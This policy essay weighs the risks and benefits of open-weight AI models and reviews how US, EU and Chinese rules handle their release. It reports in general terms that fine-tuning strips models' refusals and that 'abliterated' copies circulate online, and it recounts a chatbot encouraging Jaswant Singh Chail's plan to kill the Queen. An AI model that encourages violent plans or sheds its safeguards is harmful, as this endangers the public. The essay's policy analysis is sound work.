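Hackers have an obvious use for AI because they already work with software, but it is less clear that terrorists do. In May 2026 Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued that a technology's capabilities are only part of what attracts terrorists, who also need it to be easy to get and use and to have the effect they want on the public.

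On this view, terrorists are inventive mainly in finding new uses for ordinary things. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built bombs with a cheap pocket timer that a Swiss company had designed to remind drivers about parking meters. More ambitious technology has often disappointed. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious capability. A group with a method that works has little reason to risk a new one. CSIS notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

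Hadley replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is itself a cheap and simple tool. This reply is most convincing on the question of secrecy. Glazzard and colleagues suggested that terrorists might avoid AI partly because using a service could expose their plans or leave evidence. A private copy has no account and no logs, which mostly removes that reason for avoiding AI.

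His claim that such a model is reliable is less convincing. Removing safeguards can damage a model, and a beginner may not notice when its advice is wrong. That is a serious drawback for someone handling explosives, and terrorists tend to prefer methods they know will work. Running a strong model privately is also harder than opening a chatbot. The Delhi suspect reportedly used ChatGPT, which suggests that convenience can outweigh secrecy, although attackers who use private models are less likely to appear in the record.

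Hadley worries most about people who radicalise themselves alone. He argues that a model can harm them without supplying any technical secret, by treating a violent project as reasonable and helping with one small difficulty after another. There is at least one precedent. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested with a crossbow at Windsor Castle in 2021, had talked to a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Such encouragement could lead someone with a grudge to form violent intentions, which would enlarge the actor pool. The formula leaves out this effect because it takes people's intentions as given.

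Glazzard and colleagues doubt that AI will do this on a large scale. People usually become terrorists through a long process that involves other people, and technology rarely causes it on its own. The known cases are too few to settle the question. AI played some part in more than 30 plots, which shows that terrorists use it, but it may not have made most of those terrorists any more dangerous.

Their argument also applies better to typical terrorists than to the rare ones who want to kill on a vast scale. Most groups have shown little interest in biological weapons, according to CSIS, and will probably go on preferring guns and bombs. But someone who does want a biological weapon can't get the same result with a gun. Aum Shinrikyo attempted something difficult and unreliable because of what it hoped to achieve. The habits of ordinary terrorists are evidence that such people are few, which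 was already the first premise of the argument for calm, but not of how much harm one of them could do with a capable model stripped of its safeguards.

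## How governments and platforms weigh open release

Governments have to decide on open weights policy without knowing how often criminals and terrorists use these models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Waiting is especially risky with open weights, because governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

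### The American decision of 2024

In an official review published in July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government watch for risks from open-weight models but not restrict the ones then available (NTIA, 2024). The agency judged the models by marginal risk and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It added that a ban would stop researchers from gathering the missing evidence.

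The plan was to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare responses in advance. The government would consider stepping in once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Its stricter options included licensing models before release and requiring hosting sites to keep restricted weights off their platforms.

The capability lag between closed and open-weight models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", was one thing to watch, because a restriction achieves much less once an open-weight model has caught up.

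This policy was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it relied on monitoring, and NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Governments also now have less time to act before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Most 2026 estimates are between three and seven months, and legislatures rarely pass a law that quickly.

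### The United States in late 2026

In his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary review scheme. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of hacking ability. The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "publication, release, or distribution" of models, a phrase broad enough to cover open weights.

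Thirty days of review is more useful for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because the developer can still fix a closed model later if reviewers miss something. The scheme also selects models only by hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

In practice, the review has been less voluntary than the order suggests. OpenAI said it began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview because the government asked it to, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Axios later reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials could probably put similar pressure on an American company planning to publish weights, but they have much less influence over Moonshot or Z.AI. Senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that this "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gives customers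 more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

Three bills would strengthen federal review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for testing and set no binding federal safety standards.

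Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, releasing a model's weights or giving users a new way to fine-tune it would count as a "substantial modification" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that already offered a model as a service would therefore have to consider the risk again before publishing the weights.

That text also addresses marginal risk. It excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model. A developer could not justify a release by pointing to an equally dangerous model already online, so the baseline would not shift with each release. However, another clause counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a company's lawyers might argue that anything a downloadable model can provide is public.

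The July text covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. That could become a problem because developers keep finding ways to build better models with fewer resources. NTIA had warned that any numerical measure may become outdated, citing a Llama 3 model that beat a Llama 2 model almost nine times its size on several benchmarks.

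Congress is also considering legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such publicity may steer businesses away from Chinese models, but it won't deter attackers, who may want a model with weak safeguards.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act already covers powerful open-weight models. As adopted in 2024, it exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose "systemic risk". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER text. Developers can contest the presumption.

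A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model, because developers can't easily monitor a model after people download it. Signatories, including OpenAI and the French open-weight developer Mistral, agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to Bengio and colleagues, who expected full enforcement of the code to begin in mid-2026. Even with full compliance, reports about open-weight models will probably be incomplete, since developers often won't know what people do with their copies.

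Gomes identifies a gap in the European rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing to count. Closing the gap might not achieve much, because a person who anonymously uploads a model with its refusals removed is unlikely to comply. It makes more sense to require the original developer to test how the model behaves without its refusals.

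China's interim measures of 2023 apply to both open and closed models. As of mid-2025, *Beyond the Binary* found that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of advanced models.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The exemption makes sense because export controls can't recall a published model. The licensing could matter more, because if it applied to the weights of new models, Chinese officials would have the legal power to review them before release. But the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so the draft doesn't suggest that Chinese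 open-weight releases are about to stop.

### What the international reviews conclude

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no specific policy recommendations. But Bengio and colleagues write that developers should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, including what attackers could do by fine-tuning the model. They also identify several gaps in current knowledge. Researchers can't reliably measure how well safeguards would withstand real attacks. It is unclear who should be accountable when someone causes harm with an open-weight model they have modified. There is little concrete evidence on how well most protective measures outside AI would work against AI-enabled threats.

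The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a list of research priorities that came out of a meeting in May. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind closed ones and links them to many incidents of misuse, though it doesn't estimate their share of all such incidents. It describes filtering training data as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Because prevention alone can't be relied on once weights are public, the 2026 edition made societal resilience, or preparing society for failures and misuse, one of its four main research areas.

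Its other priorities include studies of how much models help attackers, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and tools for tracing harmful models. Governments would need most of these to run the system of warning signs and thresholds that NTIA proposed in 2024. Two years later, researchers were still working out how to build its parts.

The two reviews largely agree, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired one and sat on the steering committee of the other, and several of the same people helped write both.

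### The case for publishing weights

Open weights have made much of the research on AI safeguards possible. Because Meta had published Llama 2, Lermen and colleagues could show how little it costs to remove the model's refusals. Outsiders can also look for flaws the developer missed, though they may not find them.

The benefits extend well beyond research. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most organisations can afford, but open weights let them adapt an existing model to a neglected language or to medical note-taking. The monetary value of this is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledges that few studies have looked at open-weight AI itself.

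Another advantage of open weights is privacy. A hospital, for example, can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Attackers get the same privacy, and it is hard to see how a developer could offer it to hospitals but not attackers.

Open weights also offer many countries some independence, because a government without the means to train a model can still download one and adapt it. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where customers rent computing, in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the specialised chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

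This argument became more persuasive in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone, including foreign customers who had done nothing wrong. Nobody can cut off a Brazilian hospital's access to a model it has downloaded and runs itself, because released weights can't be recalled, which is also what makes releasing them dangerous.

Open weights can lower prices too. Any company with enough servers can offer the same model, so hosts compete until the price approaches the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues that price is the main reason Chinese models are winning, and that developers can't plan around American releases because they are voluntary and irregular. It proposes giving American companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and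 the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

The proposal would probably add little risk if the released models were no better than Chinese ones already available. But a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model on time, and "passing" would need a clear definition. Otherwise, a company could meet its commitment to publish by choosing a lenient evaluator.

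Open-weight models also help defenders. Mythos was available only to vetted organisations, while the filters on Fable interrupted ordinary security work. A small company that couldn't get into a vetted programme could use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own software.

Some of these benefits don't require weights that anyone can download. NTIA suggested structured access for researchers, which would let approved people study a model without making it public. Privacy and independence are harder to provide this way because they depend on having a copy that nobody else controls. But a hospital that summarises patients' notes doesn't need a model that can build browser exploits, so careful filtering could preserve most of the benefit. Security work is an exception because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers.

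### Whether restriction misses the target

Gomes argues that restricting open weights could undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The argument about fine-tuning goes as follows:

1. The main reason for restricting weights is that attackers can fine-tune away a model's refusals.
2. Qi and colleagues did this to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own service, as well as to an open one.
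3. Fine-tuning is therefore a weakness of any model that customers can retrain.
4. A restriction on publishing weights leaves this weakness in place.

The first three steps are largely right, but the fourth overstates how similar closed and open models are. A provider can monitor fine-tuning on its own service and how customers later use the altered model, but a developer can't monitor either once people download its model.

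A provider that checks only the fine-tuning examples might miss an attack, because training on harmless-looking data can also weaken refusals. But it would have another chance to catch the attack when the customer asked the altered model for something dangerous. Restricting weights therefore addresses a large part of the fine-tuning problem if companies monitor their services, though Gomes would be much closer to the truth if they didn't.

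Gomes also argues that restrictions would push people towards unofficial channels, foreign providers and places with less oversight. The evidence comes from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would evade one on open weights or whether oversight would get worse overall. Still, this is the better of the two arguments, because people could switch to good foreign models that are already available without smuggling anything.

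Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips instead of restricting weights. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, and the most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying. But removing refusals takes so little computing that it would probably never appear in these records, which is the same gap Gomes finds in the European rules. A model that can run only on approved hardware and can't be freely copied is also hardly an open-weight model any more. Gomes accepts that older chips without these controls would remain in use for years.

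### What each measure does to the actor pool

In the formula for the actor pool, measures aimed at AI models mostly affect A, the people who could act only with AI help. Checks outside AI can also reduce U, the people who can act without it.

| Measure | Who it could stop | Who it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | People in A, until the weights come out | Everyone afterwards |
| Tests before release | People in A who need an ability that existing open-weight models lack | Anyone who can use a model already published or one from a developer that doesn't test |
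| Duties on model libraries | Casual users in A who look for a stripped model on a well-known site | People who find a copy elsewhere or already have one |
| Duties on companies that run models for others | People in A who can't run a strong model themselves | People with their own hardware, or a host that ignores the rules |
| DNA-synthesis screening | People in A or U who need to order dangerous genetic material | Hackers, and people who find an unscreened supplier |
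| Faster patching | Hackers in A or U who rely on known flaws | Hackers with unknown flaws, and people planning biological attacks |

Staged release and tests before release work best together, because tests give the developer a reason to stop and a staged release gives outsiders time to find what the tests missed. Neither affects models that people have already downloaded.

Model libraries such as Hugging Face could remove copies modified for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a significant barrier to casual malicious users but not to motivated ones. Hugging Face lists thousands of models under the label "abliterated", so many would be easy to find at first. But if the site deleted everything with that label, people would probably stop using the label. A broad rule would also remove models used for research or violent fiction, so it would be better to begin with the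 most capable models.

Duties on companies that host models for others look more promising, at least for models too large for most attackers to run themselves. Hosts could check who their customers are and screen their requests, though Epoch AI's Firefox test suggests that some now do very little. Like Anthropic, hosts would have difficulty telling attackers from security researchers, and customers could move to a host in another country.

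DNA-synthesis screening applies at a later stage. Companies that make genetic material to order check the requested sequence, the customer or both. Screening can therefore stop some people in U, whom no AI safeguard can affect. The experts forecast a large fall in risk, but their forecast doesn't separate the effect of screening from that of AI safeguards.

The earlier invented numbers show why checks that cover both U and A can be very useful. With 10 people in U, 100 in A and safeguards that stop 20% of A, the pool is 90. If hosts' checks doubled that share to 40%, the pool would fall to 70. If instead a check outside AI stopped half the people in each group, the pool would fall from 90 to 45 with no change in AI safeguards. AI safeguards alone would have to stop 65% of A to get the same result. Real checks might stop far fewer than half, especially among experts who know how to avoid them.

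Faster patching does something similar for hacking. The June executive order called for a clearinghouse to find flaws, check them and help distribute the fixes, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure taking part voluntarily. It also told officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. This help is important because attackers can use a published fix to attack anyone who hasn't installed it, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed. A clearinghouse that only produced fixes faster could therefore make organisations that are slow to install them less safe.

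Spending on resilience is still small. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in total for projects to protect societal systems, according to Bengio and colleagues, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to resilience and other causes combined.

### What one country can do

If the United States banned American companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, the best model available to attackers would barely change. By Raschka's December figures, the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed China's Kimi K3.1 Pro by almost three months, so an attacker who wanted the most capable downloadable model would already be using the Chinese one. A ban would matter more if American companies were about to take the lead, or if their models were much easier to run.

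Delay is a problem even for an effective law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months, anything the best closed model could do when the bill passed would probably be available in a downloadable model at least six months before most of the law applied. The law could still restrict later abilities, but only in models from developers within its reach.

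American policy can indirectly influence foreign releases. If American companies got better at stopping people from using fake accounts to copy their models' abilities, developers that rely on copying would fall further behind and defenders would have more time. Better security against theft would also help, because a thief who published the weights of a leading closed model would immediately eliminate the lag between closed and open models. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights.

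An agreement between the United States and China on open weights would do more than either country could alone, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American. NTIA argued in 2024 that the effectiveness of restrictions on weights would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. The Singapore Consensus calls the management of open-weight misuse a shared international interest, which seems right, since a pandemic or a computer worm would spread beyond the country that published the model. But China gains customers and influence from its open models, and countries without their own AI industry would have good reason to oppose a deal that left them dependent on foreign services.

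DNA screening needs some international cooperation too, because a buyer may be able to order from a country that doesn't require it. Patching software needs much less, because a government can help its own hospitals and utilities install fixes faster without waiting for other countries to agree. The fixes will work whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese model or no AI model.
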